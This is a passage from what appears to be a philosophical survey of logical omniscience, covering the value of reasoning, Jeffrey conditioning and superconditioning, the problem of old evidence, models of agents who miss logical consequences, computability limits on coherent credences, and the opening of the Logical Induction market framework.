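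The same gap affects Pettigrew's account of ideal agents. He argues that an agent with unlimited computing power and storage, which can acquire logical knowledge immediately and at no cost, ought to acquire all of it. Such an agent would still have to go and look for evidence, which has a cost, so it need not know every fact about the world. This is a new argument for Declan Smithies's claim that rationality requires omniscience about logic but not about empirical matters. The accuracy version of the theorem makes the argument general, because it applies even when no decision depends on the truth in question. But both versions require an agent to acquire free information only if it gives some credence to a result that would change its mind. An agent that began certain of the wrong digit would be permitted, but not required, to compute the right one, so the argument establishes omniscience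 only for agents whose starting credences leave the truth open.

### The regress

Deciding whether to reason also takes reasoning. In the pi bet, the decision is easy when the cost of the computation is known, but often it is unknown. Suppose it could be $2 or $12, with equal credence in each. Someone who computes regardless expects to net $10 − $7 = $3, which beats the $1 expected from guessing. If they learned the cost first, they would compute when it was $2, netting $8, and guess when it was $12, for an expected $1. That averages $4.50, so learning the cost is worth up to $1.50. Now suppose learning it would itself cost either $1 or $2, again with equal credence. Knowing which in advance would be worth 25 cents, but finding that out may also take an unknown amount of time.

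The stakes here shrink quickly, from $9 to $1.50 to $0.25, which is why sensible people stop early. No theorem guarantees that they will always shrink this fast. The calculations also get harder as the stakes get smaller, and a person who insisted on justifying every step would never reach the bet. Savage asked whether allowing for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox, and this regress is at least one way it might.

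The regress never starts if Pettigrew's rule is read as saying that people ought to reason when the expected gain exceeds the cost, whether or not they have compared the two. But this reading still demands a limited form of omniscience, because people would have to know the value of their own thinking. The expected gain is a mathematical consequence of their credences and utilities, and people can fail to see such consequences. If we excuse the student for not having worked out that Peirce's law is a logical truth, it is hard to blame her for not having worked out that the truth table was worth $3.

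It is more promising to assess habits of thinking than each decision to think. A rule such as "check any sum that involves more than a week's pay" takes almost no thought to apply and can do well on average. Bounded optimality is the standard that applies this idea to whole programs running on limited machines. It needs a judge outside the agent to compare the alternatives.

### Learning something you had no credence in

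Once the student has reasoned, her credences have to change. If her tutor tells her that Peirce's law is true, she learns a claim she already had a credence in, so she can update by conditionalizing on it. The person who untangled the third sentence about the keys can't update this way, because they had no credence in what they discovered.

Ordinary perception poses a similar problem. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey borrows an example from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, in which you are about to hear a recording of Shakespeare. You know that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and give each a credence of about 0.5. As soon as you hear the voice, your credence in Gielgud rises to 0.9. Something definite about the sound justifies the change, but you cannot put it into a sentence and would not recognise the sentence if someone else wrote it.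 So there is no proposition E for you to conditionalize on.

In such cases, Jeffrey's rule takes your new credences about who is reading as given and uses them to recalculate your other credences. Suppose your credence that the reader loved Vivien Leigh is 0.8 if he is Olivier and 0.1 if he is Gielgud. Your overall credence that he loved her starts at 0.45 and falls to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17 after you hear the voice. This is correct as long as you learned nothing from the voice about either man's feelings, so that the 0.8 and 0.1 stay the same.

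Bas van Fraassen showed that, under certain conditions, we can also describe such a change as learning a proposition in which the person previously had no credence. Pettigrew applies this idea to logic and calls it superconditioning. We find weights for the person's worlds that reproduce their present credences. When the person rules out some worlds, we delete the weights of those worlds and scale up the rest so that they add up to 1 again.

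His example continues the story of the keys from when the person knows that C means "A or B". They have credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B", but have not assigned one to "A and B". They are about to find out whether A and B are both true.

| World | A | B | A or B | Weight before | Weight after learning "not both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | 2/12 | 0 |
| 3 | true | false | true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
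| 5 | false | true | true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| 8 | false | false | false | 3/12 | 3/10 |

The weights before the discovery reproduce the credences. For example, A is true in worlds 1 and 3, whose weights sum to 3/12, or 1/4. If the person learns that A and B are both true, only world 1 remains and all three credences become 1. If they learn that A and B are not both true, the credences become 1/10 in A, 3/5 in B and 7/10 in "A or B". The last is now the sum of the other two, as it should be when A and B exclude each other.

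For such a plan to fit the person's old credences, the old credence in each claim must equal the average of the two planned credences, weighted by 2/12 for "both" and 10/12 for "not both". For A this gives 2/12 × 1 + 10/12 × 1/10 = 1/4. Pettigrew proves that if no choice of weights makes a person's credences and plan fit together in this way, a bookie can sell them some bets now and others after the discovery, and they will lose money in every world they consider possible. He proves a matching result for accuracy. The usual arguments that a person should expect to do best by conditionalizing do not apply here, because they use prior credences in worlds, and this person has credences only in three sentences.

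In this example only one set of weights fits. Often many sets fit and nothing in the theory favours one over another, so the rule leaves much of the answer open. The person in the last section, who did not yet know what C meant, had credences of 0.4 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.2 in C. If we weight the eight worlds as though the sentences were independent, learning what C means changes these credences to about 0.18, 0.13 and 0.26. But we could fit the old credences just as well by giving 0.2 to world 1, 0.1 each to worlds 2 and 4, and 0.6 to world 8, and then the same discovery changes all three to 0.25.

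The value of thinking becomes indefinite for the same reason. Suppose someone has credences of 0.4 in one formula and 0.3 in another, and can win $10 for saying correctly whether both are true. The weight on both being true could be anything from 0 to 0.3, so working out the answer could be worth anything from nothing to $3. Pettigrew says that credences require an option only if it is best on every set of weights that fits them. On that test, this person need not work out the answer if doing so costs them anything.

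### The problem of old evidence

Philosophers of science discuss a more famous case of logical learning. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, shifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known of the anomaly for more than fifty years when Einstein showed in 1915 that his new theory of gravity accounted for it. Physicists took this as strong evidence for the theory.

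Clark Glymour argued in *Theory and Evidence* (1980) that Bayesians cannot explain why the anomalous shift in Mercury's perihelion supported Einstein's theory. Let H be the theory and E the shift. Einstein was already certain of E, so P(E) = 1 and P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(H). Conditioning on E therefore could not raise his credence in H, and the same holds for any hypothesis and any evidence a scientist is already certain of.

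Daniel Garber replied in 1983 that Einstein discovered the logical fact that H entails E, not E itself. Pettigrew explains that this reply works only if Einstein had a credence in that fact. Otherwise, learning it would only rule out the world where H is true and E is false, which already had a credence of zero because E was certain. If we include "H entails E" among the propositions, four worlds with E true remain. Suppose their credences are as follows.

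| | H entails E | H does not entail E |
|---|---|---|
| H true | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| H false | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Learning the entailment raises the credence in H from 0.20 to 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.60. But other coherent choices of numbers lower it. If we replace the two entries in the left-hand column with 0.02 and 0.23, and the two in the right-hand column with 0.18 and 0.57, the credence in H again starts at 0.20 but falls to 0.08. Garber showed that learning an entailment can support a theory, but did not show that it should.

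Jeffrey thought old evidence was the only really troubling problem in Glymour's case against Bayesians, and preferred to call it the problem of "new explanation of common knowledge". With help from John Etchemendy, David Lewis and Calvin Normore, he added conditions under which credence in the theory has to rise. The main idea is that calculating what a theory implies could show that it is false. Suppose Einstein has a credence of 0.2 in his theory H. He is sure that H will imply a definite figure for the shift in Mercury's perihelion, and has a credence of 0.25 that it will be the observed one. Because he knows the true value, he knows that H is false if it implies any other figure. His entire 0.2 credence in H therefore falls within the 0.25 he gives to a match, and if the calculation yields the observed figure, his credence in H must rise to 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8. The argument fails if the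 mere discovery that H has definite implications about Mercury would count heavily enough against H.

In *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2015), Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson weakened the assumptions. They replaced the claim that H entails E with the claim that H adequately explains E, and added the claim that a rival theory adequately explains E. Roughly, they require H to be more credible when it explains E than when it does not, whatever is true of the rival. A scientist's credence in H must then rise when they learn that H explains E. These assumptions are easy to accept, though someone who doubted that explaining known facts is a merit in a theory would reject them.

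Van Fraassen raised a different difficulty in 1988, about the sentence "H entails E". Garber requires little more than that E is true whenever H and this sentence are both true, and many relations weaker than entailment meet that requirement. If we add enough rules to make "entails" mean entailment, the person has to know much of the logic they were supposed to be ignorant of. Pettigrew's framework eases the problem, because it lets a person learn gradually what "entails" means. Someone who doesn't yet grasp the word has not ruled out a world where H and "H entails E" are true but E is false. When they grasp it, they delete that world directly, by superconditioning.

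Ellery Eells and John Earman raised a further objection, that Garber changed the subject. Physicists today are certain of Mercury's shift and certain that Einstein's theory implies it, so neither fact can raise their credence in the theory any further. Yet they still cite the shift as evidence, and a student who hears of the theory and its success in the same lecture is right to be impressed. Eells pointed out that evidence discovered after a theory is proposed also becomes old. The bending of starlight was news in 1919 and is common knowledge now, but it supports the theory just as strongly. Garber, Jeffrey, and Hartmann and Fitelson explain why Einstein's confidence grew in 1915, but not why the evidence is still good.

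Jan Sprenger addressed this in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2015) by reading the probabilities as suppositions. We set aside our knowledge that the shift occurs and ask how strongly we would expect it if the theory were true, and how strongly if it were false. The answers can differ widely even for someone who is certain of E, so E can still support the theory. The drawbacks are that support no longer means a rise in anyone's actual credence, and that people may disagree about what to expect from Mercury if the theory is false, since that depends on which other theories they have in mind.

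Benjamin Eva and Hartmann focused on those other theories in *On the Origins of Old Evidence* (2020). On their account, known evidence confirms a hypothesis when we become more confident that it is the only way to account for that evidence. Astronomers had once explained Mercury's motion by an unseen planet, Vulcan, and searched for it without success. Each failed search strengthened the case for Einstein's theory, although nobody learned anything new from it about Mercury's orbit or what the theory implies. How strongly Mercury's orbit supports the theory then depends on how much credence a physicist reserves for explanations nobody has thought of.

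## Ways to model an agent who misses logical consequences

Schwarz's careless chess move makes a good test case for models of missed consequences. The player knew four facts about the position that his move would create:

1. The opponent could move a bishop to a certain square.
2. The player would then have to answer with A or B.
3. After A, the opponent could give checkmate with X.
4. After B, the opponent could give checkmate with Y.

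It takes three short inferences to see that the move loses. Facts 1 and 2 imply that the opponent can force a choice between A and B, and facts 3 and 4 imply that both choices allow mate. The third combines these results to conclude that the opponent can force mate.

Suppose the player is certain of each of the four facts when he makes the move, but has a credence of only 0.05 that it loses. This violates the probability axioms, because the facts entail that the move loses. Four kinds of model are meant to describe him.

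| Model | Why the player misses the mate | His credence that the move loses |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible worlds | He has not ruled out a world where the four facts hold and the move is safe | 0.05 |
| Awareness | The mate has not come to his attention | 1, although he does not know that the move loses |
| Limited steps | He has not made the three inferences | 0.05, rising to 1 after three steps |
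| Fragmented belief | He cannot use all four facts while choosing a move | Depends on his situation |

### Worlds that only look possible

In 1975 Hintikka, whose logic of knowledge had the same problem, proposed adding worlds that look possible but are not. An impossible world is a list of the sentences that count as true there. The list may contain a contradiction or leave out something that follows from the sentences on it. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, adapt the idea to credences. An agent's credence in a claim is the total weight of the worlds, logically possible or not, where the claim is true.

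A model of the chess player needs only two worlds, and the four facts are true in both. The move loses in one world, which has weight 0.05, and is safe in the other, which has weight 0.95. The model therefore gives the credences we assumed and correctly predicts that he will make the move.

This method is too permissive because it can describe anyone, even a person who is certain that it is sunny and windy but doubts that it is sunny. The model has no way to represent that person as more confused than the chess player.

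### Sentences that have not come to mind

The awareness models that Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern published in 1988 keep every world logically possible but add a list of the sentences the agent is aware of. The agent knows a sentence if it is on the list and true in every world the agent considers possible. If a player knows four facts that together imply that a move loses, the move loses in every world he considers possible. He therefore fails to know that it loses only if "the move loses" is missing from his list.

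Modelling which topics a person grasps works well for people who lack a concept. In *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026) adapt the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's example of William III of England, who knew that England could avoid a war with France but had no concept of nuclear war. "England can avoid war with France" is logically equivalent to "England can avoid war with France, and it either can or cannot avoid nuclear war with France". In their models, a person is ignorant of any sentence whose topic they do not grasp, so William can know the first sentence and be ignorant of the second.

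The chess player understands every concept he needs. If a friend asked whether the move might lose, he would understand the question and answer that it probably wouldn't. But considering the question adds the sentence "the move loses" to his list, so the model wrongly implies that he knows the move loses.

A modeller could instead use an awareness model, which lists only the sentences whose truth the player can work out. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, consider this approach for Alice, who does not know whether a large number n is prime. If n is in fact prime, the model needs only one world, with "n is prime" left off Alice's list. This represents her inability to compute the answer, but not that she thinks n might be composite, which an impossible-worlds model represents with a world where n is composite. Similarly, the chess player thinks his move is probably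 safe, but an awareness model contains no world in which it is.

### Why adding probabilities separates the models

Halpern and Pucella compare these two approaches with two others. One lists what the agent knows, and the other uses an algorithm that returns "yes", "no" or "?" when checking whether a sentence is true. Earlier work had shown that all four are equally expressive without probabilities, meaning that for any finite list of sentences, each approach has a model in which the agent knows exactly those sentences.

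For awareness models, the proof uses an agent who considers no world possible. Every sentence is then true in all the worlds the agent considers, because there are none, so the awareness list alone determines what the agent knows. In an impossible-worlds model, one impossible world where exactly the listed sentences are true gives the same result.

Halpern and Pucella point out that the equivalence fails once the agent must consider some world possible. Probabilities require this because the weights must add up to 1, and an empty set of worlds has weight 0. Since all the worlds in an awareness model are logically possible, the probabilities on them obey the usual axioms. The awareness list limits what the agent knows but does not affect the probabilities. So the chess player's probability of losing is 1 in such a model, even when he does not know that the move loses. The number makes sense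 as an objective probability, but it cannot be his credence, or he would have chosen another move.

In an impossible-worlds model, the weights of the worlds also add up to 1, but the credences in a sentence and its negation need not. Suppose "it will rain" is true in every world, and "it will not rain" is also true in worlds with a total weight of 0.5. The credences in the two sentences are then 1 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5. Halpern and Pucella prove that the only constraint left on each credence is that it lies between 0 and 1.

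They suggest choosing a model according to why the agent falls short. A model of awareness suits an agent who has never thought of a possibility. A model that gives the agent an algorithm suits an eavesdropper who can read an encrypted message only if she holds the key, because we can say exactly which messages she can extract. They prefer impossible worlds for Alice, but admit that it is often unclear which ones to use.

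They propose that people describe possibilities only in outline and discard those that fail a simple test. If Alice wants to know which of ten numbers are prime, she starts with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 worlds, one for each way of sorting the numbers into primes and composites. All but one are impossible. She can quickly rule out the worlds where 3 is composite, and can rule out others with more computation. Her descriptions of the worlds leave out how multiplication works there, so she can consider them without noticing anything wrong.

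This partly answers Schwarz's question about which impossible situation the chess player had in mind. The world where his move is safe could be an outline that leaves out the bishop. But then the model no longer represents his knowledge that the bishop could move there, which he would have confirmed at once if asked.

### Why subtle contradictions do not survive

An obvious way to make impossible-worlds models less permissive is to restrict the worlds. One method requires every world to obey a logic weaker than classical logic, such as intuitionistic logic, in which not every sentence of the form "P or not-P" is valid. Skipper and Bjerring object that this makes the agent omniscient about the weaker logic instead. Using intuitionistic logic would also not help to model the chess player, because all three of the inferences he missed are valid in it.

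A more appealing method allows worlds with subtle contradictions but excludes those with blatant ones. One way to do this is to require that if a sentence follows from others in one trivial step, it is true in every world where they are true. Skipper and Bjerring show that this requirement excludes every impossible world in which some logical consequence is missing. For example, in the world where the four facts are true but "the move loses" is not, at least one of the three inferences must have true premises and an untrue conclusion, since otherwise "the move loses" would be true. Each inference is trivial, so the requirement excludes this world.

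The same reasoning applies to a proof with a thousand steps. If its premises are true in a world and its conclusion is not, at least one step fails there. The reasoning holds wherever we draw the line between trivial and difficult steps, provided the elementary rules of logic count as trivial.

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give a version of the argument that uses only credences. Suppose a person's credence never falls when they move from a sentence to an obvious consequence. If A₁ obviously entails A₂, which obviously entails A₃, and so on up to Aₙ, then

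c(A₁) ≤ c(A₂) ≤ … ≤ c(Aₙ).

The person therefore has at least as much credence in Aₙ as in A₁, however hard it is to see the connection between them. If a single set of credences respects all the obvious entailments, it must also respect many that are far from obvious.

### A limited number of steps

Skipper and Bjerring conclude that we should model logical competence by what an agent can do next, and leave the agent's present worlds unrestricted. They choose a set of inference rules and a number n of steps the agent can take. Premises n-entail a conclusion if the agent can derive it from them in at most n applications of the rules. The facts about the bishop and the player's forced answers 1-entail that the opponent can force a choice between A and B. Together, the four facts 3-entail that the move loses, but they do not 2-entail it. The model avoids the collapse because n-entailment, unlike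 ordinary entailment, is not transitive.

When the agent reasons, each impossible world keeps its weight and gains sentences n-entailed by those already true there. The chess player's initial credence that the move loses is 0.05. In three steps of reasoning, he can add "the move loses" to the other world too, which raises his credence to 1.

Skipper and Bjerring prove that this holds generally. If A n-entails B and the agent has credence x in A, then some n-step process of reasoning leaves the agent with a credence of at least x in B. The agent can also become certain of any logical truth that has a proof of at most n steps. An agent with n = 0 cannot reason at all, while one with a complete set of rules and no limit on n is logically omniscient.

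The framework also needs a different definition of conditional credence. The usual formula relies on the credence in "A and B", but in an impossible world A and B may both be true when "A and B" is not. Suppose the credence in B is 0.8, the worlds where A and B are both true have a total weight of 0.6, and the credence in "A and B" is only 0.3. The usual formula gives 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. Skipper and Bjerring instead use the worlds where both sentences are true, which gives 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Bayes' theorem still holds under their definition.

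Reasoning only adds sentences to a world, which is a more awkward feature. After the chess player has worked out that his move loses, the world where it was safe still contains "the move is safe" and still has a weight of 0.95. His credence is then 1 that the move loses and 0.95 that it does not. One natural repair is to delete any world that contains both a sentence and its negation and rescale the remaining weights, much as Personal Probabilism deletes worlds that a person has ruled out. Only the world where the move loses would then remain.

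Franz Berto and Mark Jago object that the model describes what agents can infer but not what they should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply, citing Harman's point about mental clutter, that a formal theory should not require people to draw every conclusion within reach. Such a theory also doesn't tell people which evidence to collect. It is reasonable to leave both questions to a separate theory, and the calculation of the value of thinking in the last section partly meets Berto and Jago's objection. It implies, for example, that a chess player should look for a mate if avoiding it is worth more than the effort of looking.

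The number of steps is still a poor measure of that effort. Suppose each side has 30 legal moves at every turn. There are then 30³ = 27,000 possible sequences of the opponent's reply, the player's answer and the mating move. The proof that the move loses is short, but the player has to find it among the other lines he could examine. If we set n at 2, the model wrongly implies that he could not follow a friend's explanation. If we set n at 3, it implies that he could have seen the mate, but does not explain why he missed it.

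### One mind, several bodies of belief

Fragmentation models start from the observation that people can use a piece of information for one purpose and fail to use it for another. Bjerring and Tang (2023) explain how Stalnaker arrived at the idea in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*. Stalnaker held that the content of a belief is a set of possible worlds, which implies that all necessary truths have the same content and that everyone believes it. He explained apparent ignorance of mathematics as ignorance about language. On his account, someone who seems to doubt a theorem doesn't know that the sentence stating it expresses the necessary truth.

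Schwarz illustrates this with someone who walks around in a T-shirt on a warm day and says he does not know whether it is above 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He knows that it is above 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, but he doesn't know how the Fahrenheit scale works.

Stalnaker saw that this explanation is not enough. A logic student may know that each axiom of a system expresses a truth and that the rules never lead from truths to falsehoods. It follows that every theorem expresses a truth, and she would know this about each theorem if she knew all the consequences of what she knows. He therefore added that a person can have several separate systems of belief, or fragments, which guide behaviour in different situations. Each is consistent and contains all its own consequences, but the person may never combine them. David Lewis, for example, wrote that he had once believed that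 Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

Elga and Rayo develop this into a decision theory. In their main example, Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. With seconds to go, Watson learns that Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within easy reach. Obviously Watson may look at it, but in the standard theory he is already certain of the answer, so even the slight effort of looking would be wasted.

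Elga and Rayo describe a person with an access table, which lists kinds of situation and gives a coherent set of credences for each. They say a person should maximise expected utility according to the credences listed for the situation he is in. Suppose someone is trying to complete the English word _ _ _ _ M T. He can spell "dreamt" and would use it correctly in an essay, but he cannot think of it now. His table has one row for when "dreamt" is in his mind and another for when it is not, and only the first gives high credence to "dreamt" being a word with that spelling.

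For the chess player, the table might look like this.

| Situation | Credence that the move loses |
|---|---|
| Choosing a move, with the bishop's reply not in mind | 0.05 |
| A friend has pointed out the bishop's reply | 1 |

This predicts that he makes the move and that he sees his mistake as soon as someone mentions the bishop. But because the first row is coherent, the probabilities it assigns to each of the four facts being false must add up to at least 0.95. At least one fact therefore has a credence of about 0.76 or less, although the player seemed certain of all four.

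Elga and Rayo reply to this kind of worry that what a person believes depends on how the whole table disposes him to act, and that the numbers in one row are not his actual degrees of confidence. The man with the crossword does not doubt that "dreamt" is a word, even if the row he is using gives it a low credence. The drawback is that we can no longer say what the chess player's credence is, only which credences would explain his behaviour in a given situation.

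The model in the first row could also avoid making the agent doubt the four facts by including worlds where words such as "loses" have unusual meanings. In a discussion that Bjerring and Tang cite, Jago objects that failing to spot a winning strategy in chess hardly seems to be ignorance of language. This is convincing, since the player could still define "checkmate" correctly.

### Thinking as a choice

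The language-based account works better for Watson, who has to understand complicated sentences. Moriarty offers him a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

The sentence is a contradiction. The first bracket simplifies to S and the last to W, and the part between them says that S and W are not both true. Watson can't see this at a glance, because in some of his possible worlds "and" and "or" do not work normally in every sentence. Elga and Rayo require them to work normally only when they apply to sentences he is attending to. As he attends to each part, he learns how its connectives work and conditionalizes every row of his table on that information. Once he has gone through the whole sentence, his credence in it is 0 in every row.

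Their decision rule also applies to whether he should work out the answer before betting. If his initial credence in the sentence is 0.2, his expected profit from taking the bet at once is 0.2 × £100 − £5 = £15. If he works out the answer first, his expected profit is 0.2 × £95 = £19, because he can refuse the bet if the sentence is false. Working out the answer is therefore worth up to £4 to him.

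### Omniscience within a fragment

Bjerring and Tang argue that under fragmentation the problem recurs within each fragment. If a single fragment contains some premises and the general rules of inference for deriving a conclusion, it also contains the conclusion, because every world in the fragment is logically possible. With just two premises and the rules for "not" and "if", a person would know extremely complicated theorems.

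A defender of Elga and Rayo's model could split the mind so finely that no fragment contains two premises and a rule. But then the model would not guarantee that people draw even the simplest conclusions, and Elga and Rayo want it to represent logical competence. A defender could also say that a person can know a rule in general without recognising a particular case of it. Bjerring and Tang reply that this usually happens when someone has not grasped the logical form of a sentence, whereas the people in their argument understand all the sentences.

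Elga and Rayo can reply that a row covers only the sentences a person is attending to. When Watson has S and W in mind, he knows how "and" works in "S and W", but not necessarily in "W and (S and W)". Bjerring and Tang find it hard to see why such a small increase in complexity should matter when he already has all the parts in mind.

Elga and Rayo's formal model never puts the general rule for "and" into a row, so the objection does not show that the model collapses into omniscience. But people know such rules, and Bjerring and Tang are right that the model cannot describe a student who looks at the truth table for "and" on a blackboard and knows that it applies to every sentence. A row containing that information would give her instant knowledge of everything that follows by that rule.

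Elga and Rayo's requirement is also too strong in some simple cases, as they acknowledge with an example from Dogramaci. A poker player wonders whether the next card from a full pack will be an ace or a heart. Elga and Rayo's model allows her only a credence of 4/52 + 13/52 − 1/52 = 16/52 in "an ace or a heart". By everyday standards, she could be reasonable without having done this sum.

### Stored information and how people find it

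Schwarz thinks the chess player already has the relevant information but has trouble accessing it. He makes the same point about explaining to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b equals 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is divisible by 3, the number and the sum a + b leave the same remainder when divided by 3. His daughter already knew every step, and the explanation only helped her put them together.

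He thinks impossible worlds describe the symptoms of such failures without explaining them. Fragmentation seems more promising to him because it allows for information that a person has but does not use. But the fragment models he knows of do not explain why someone can combine two or three facts and act on the result, yet fails with seven or eight.

A limit on the number of steps could explain this difference, but not the other failures he describes. Those arise because people store information in many formats and need it in a particular one. They may find the conversion too hard, or fail to find the right item because it is poorly indexed. A chess player might remember a mating pattern as a picture and fail to recognise it on the other side of the board, even though the proof takes no more steps there.

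Schwarz would like a model that drops the assumption of instant access without assuming details of the mind, such as whether people store information as sentences. He is not sure one exists, because the failures may depend on details that follow no simple pattern. Elga and Rayo also expect that an accurate account of what ordinary people find obvious would be too messy to describe concisely in mathematical terms.

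## Assigning probabilities to unproved mathematics

The models in the last section describe people who have missed a consequence, but they don't explain which credence such people ought to have. The chess player's 0.05 was an assumption. Yet some of the credences mathematicians have in unproved claims seem better than others. Yuan gives the example of a very large number N that nobody has tested for factors. The prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are, suggests a first credence of about 1/ln N that N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a number with about a hundred digits, that is roughly 1 in 230.

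A reasoner with enough computing power could do without such estimates in subjects where it could work out every consequence of its beliefs. For example, truth tables settle every propositional formula, including Peirce's law, and a known procedure yields any digit of pi. But no amount of computing power is enough to settle every statement of arithmetic.

### Why a faster computer would not be omniscient

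If Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, is consistent, then no program can calculate coherent credences for all sentences of arithmetic, as accurately as we like, with credence 1 in each axiom. The following argument shows why.

1. Coherence requires credence 1 in every sentence the axioms prove and credence 0 in every sentence they refute.
2. We could therefore use the program to sort sentences. Given any sentence, the sorter calculates its credence to within 0.1, answers "yes" if the result is above 0.5, and otherwise answers "no". It always stops. It says "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one, and may say either about the rest.
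3. Now write a program D that contains a copy of the sorter and applies it to the sentence "D outputs 1". (A standard theorem of computability theory allows a program to refer to its own text.) If the sorter says "yes", D outputs 0. If the sorter says "no", D outputs 1.
4. D always stops, because the sorter does. Arithmetic can prove what any program that stops will output, by following the computation step by step. So the sentence "D outputs 1" is either provable or refutable, and the sorter gets it wrong in both cases.

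| Sorter's answer about "D outputs 1" | What D outputs | What arithmetic proves | Answer the sorter should have given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | The sentence is false | No |
| No | 1 | The sentence is true | Yes |

The argument shows only that no single program, however fast it runs and however much memory it has, can give coherent credences to all the sentences of arithmetic. It does not identify a sentence that no program can settle, since a different program could easily work out what D does.

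### A limit on infinite lotteries

In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild (2026) identifies another limit, which concerns the addition rule for mutually exclusive claims. Kolmogorov also assumed countable additivity, which extends the rule from finitely many claims to infinite sequences. De Finetti objected that this rules out a fair lottery over all the natural numbers. If every ticket has the same positive credence, the credences add up to infinity, and if every ticket has credence 0, they add up to 0, although one ticket is certain to win. De Finetti was willing to give each ticket credence 0 and the whole set credence 1, which makes the credences only finitely additive.

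Lopez-Wild's theorem states that no merely finitely additive probability measure on a countably generated algebra is computable. An algebra is a collection of sets that contains the complement of each of its sets and the union of any two. It is countably generated if it can be built from a finite or infinite list of sets. "Computable" needs a special definition here because most sets of natural numbers have no finite description. A measure is computable if a machine can print better and better approximations to the probability of any set in the algebra as it reads an endless list of facts about that set. Each fact is that the set properly contains some simpler set or is properly contained in one. Technically, this definition uses the algebra's order topology and the standard encoding of sets in that topology.

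The problem with de Finetti's lottery appears when the machine tries to approximate the probability of the even numbers to within 0.1. At any moment, the machine has learned only that certain numbers are in the set and certain others are not. Those facts fit some finite set, which has probability 0, and also a set that leaves out only finitely many numbers, which has probability 1. No approximation is within 0.1 of both, so the machine can never safely print one.

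The preprint states the theorem for every countably generated algebra, which is too broad. One counterexample is the algebra that contains only the finite sets of natural numbers and the sets that leave out finitely many, because a machine can compute the fair lottery on it. Given a set in this algebra, the machine waits until it has information showing either that the set is finite, in which case it prints 0, or that the set leaves out only finitely many numbers, in which case it prints 1. It would wait forever on a set like the even numbers, but such sets are not in this algebra. The theorem holds for the algebra of all sets of natural numbers, which is the one de Finetti's lottery requires.

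Lopez-Wild concludes that a bounded agent's credences, if coherent, must be countably additive, since no one can be obliged to do what no computer could do. The restriction to computable credences matters little in practice, because most of the probability measures that statisticians use are computable. But Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2019) showed that conditionalization is not always computable, which is more awkward for Bayesians. *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando 2025) also uses computable credences to model more realistic reasoners, and studies when they converge to the truth as they observe more data. Lopez-Wild's agents still cannot be uncertain about a digit of pi, however, because their credences are in sets of outcomes.

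### Coherence over a limited set of sentences

One way to avoid the impossibility result is to require a person's credences to be coherent only over a limited set of sentences, as the logician Haim Gaifman proposed in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). On his approach, a logical relationship constrains the person's credences only if they can establish it within that set.

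For the billionth digit of pi, the set might contain the ten sentences "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9" and the statement that exactly one of them is true. The ten credences must then add up to 1, so 0.1 in each is acceptable. The long calculation that produces the digit is outside the set. If the person carries it out, its steps join the set, and the credence in the correct digit has to be 1. Limiting the requirements to the set also blocks the argument that respecting obvious entailments leads to respecting remote ones, because most of the obvious steps that connect the two are outside the set.

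But a credence of 0.91 in "the digit is 7" and 0.01 in each of the others is just as coherent over this small set. Coherence alone does not favour 0.1, and neither does Personal Probabilism. *Logical Induction* similarly objects that proposals that suspend a logical constraint until someone has proved it, including Hacking's, leave open what the credences should be in the meantime.

### A market in mathematical sentences

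*Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a standard for credences in unproved mathematical statements as those credences change over time. The credences need to become coherent only in the limit, but no efficiently computable betting strategy may be able to make unlimited profits from them at limited risk.

Each sentence corresponds to a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner publishes a list of prices every day and must buy or sell at those prices. A price of 30 cents represents a credence of 0.3. Publishing a list separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out. For example, most people already know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but have to count to tell whether a sum of fifteen ones is.

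The evidence is a slow stream of proofs. By day n, the stream has produced a finite set of theorems, such as all those with a proof of at most n characters. This set may grow each day, and no theorem is ever removed.

The traders are computer programs. On day n, a trader produces a strategy that sets its orders based on prices up to and including that day's. The trader must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time it takes to write the day's strategy grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, so it cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling when a price passes 60 cents.

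We judge how a trader is doing on day n by valuing its cash and shares in every world that agrees with the theorems published so far and obeys the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not". Many of these worlds are impossible for reasons that no one has yet discovered. A trader exploits the market if these valuations, over all days and all the worlds allowed on each day, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

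Suppose the price of "1+1=2" is always 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. Until then, the shares are worthless in some remaining world, so the trader could be down by as much as $4.50. From day 10, each share is worth $1 in every remaining world, so the trader gains another 50 cents a day forever and thus exploits the market.

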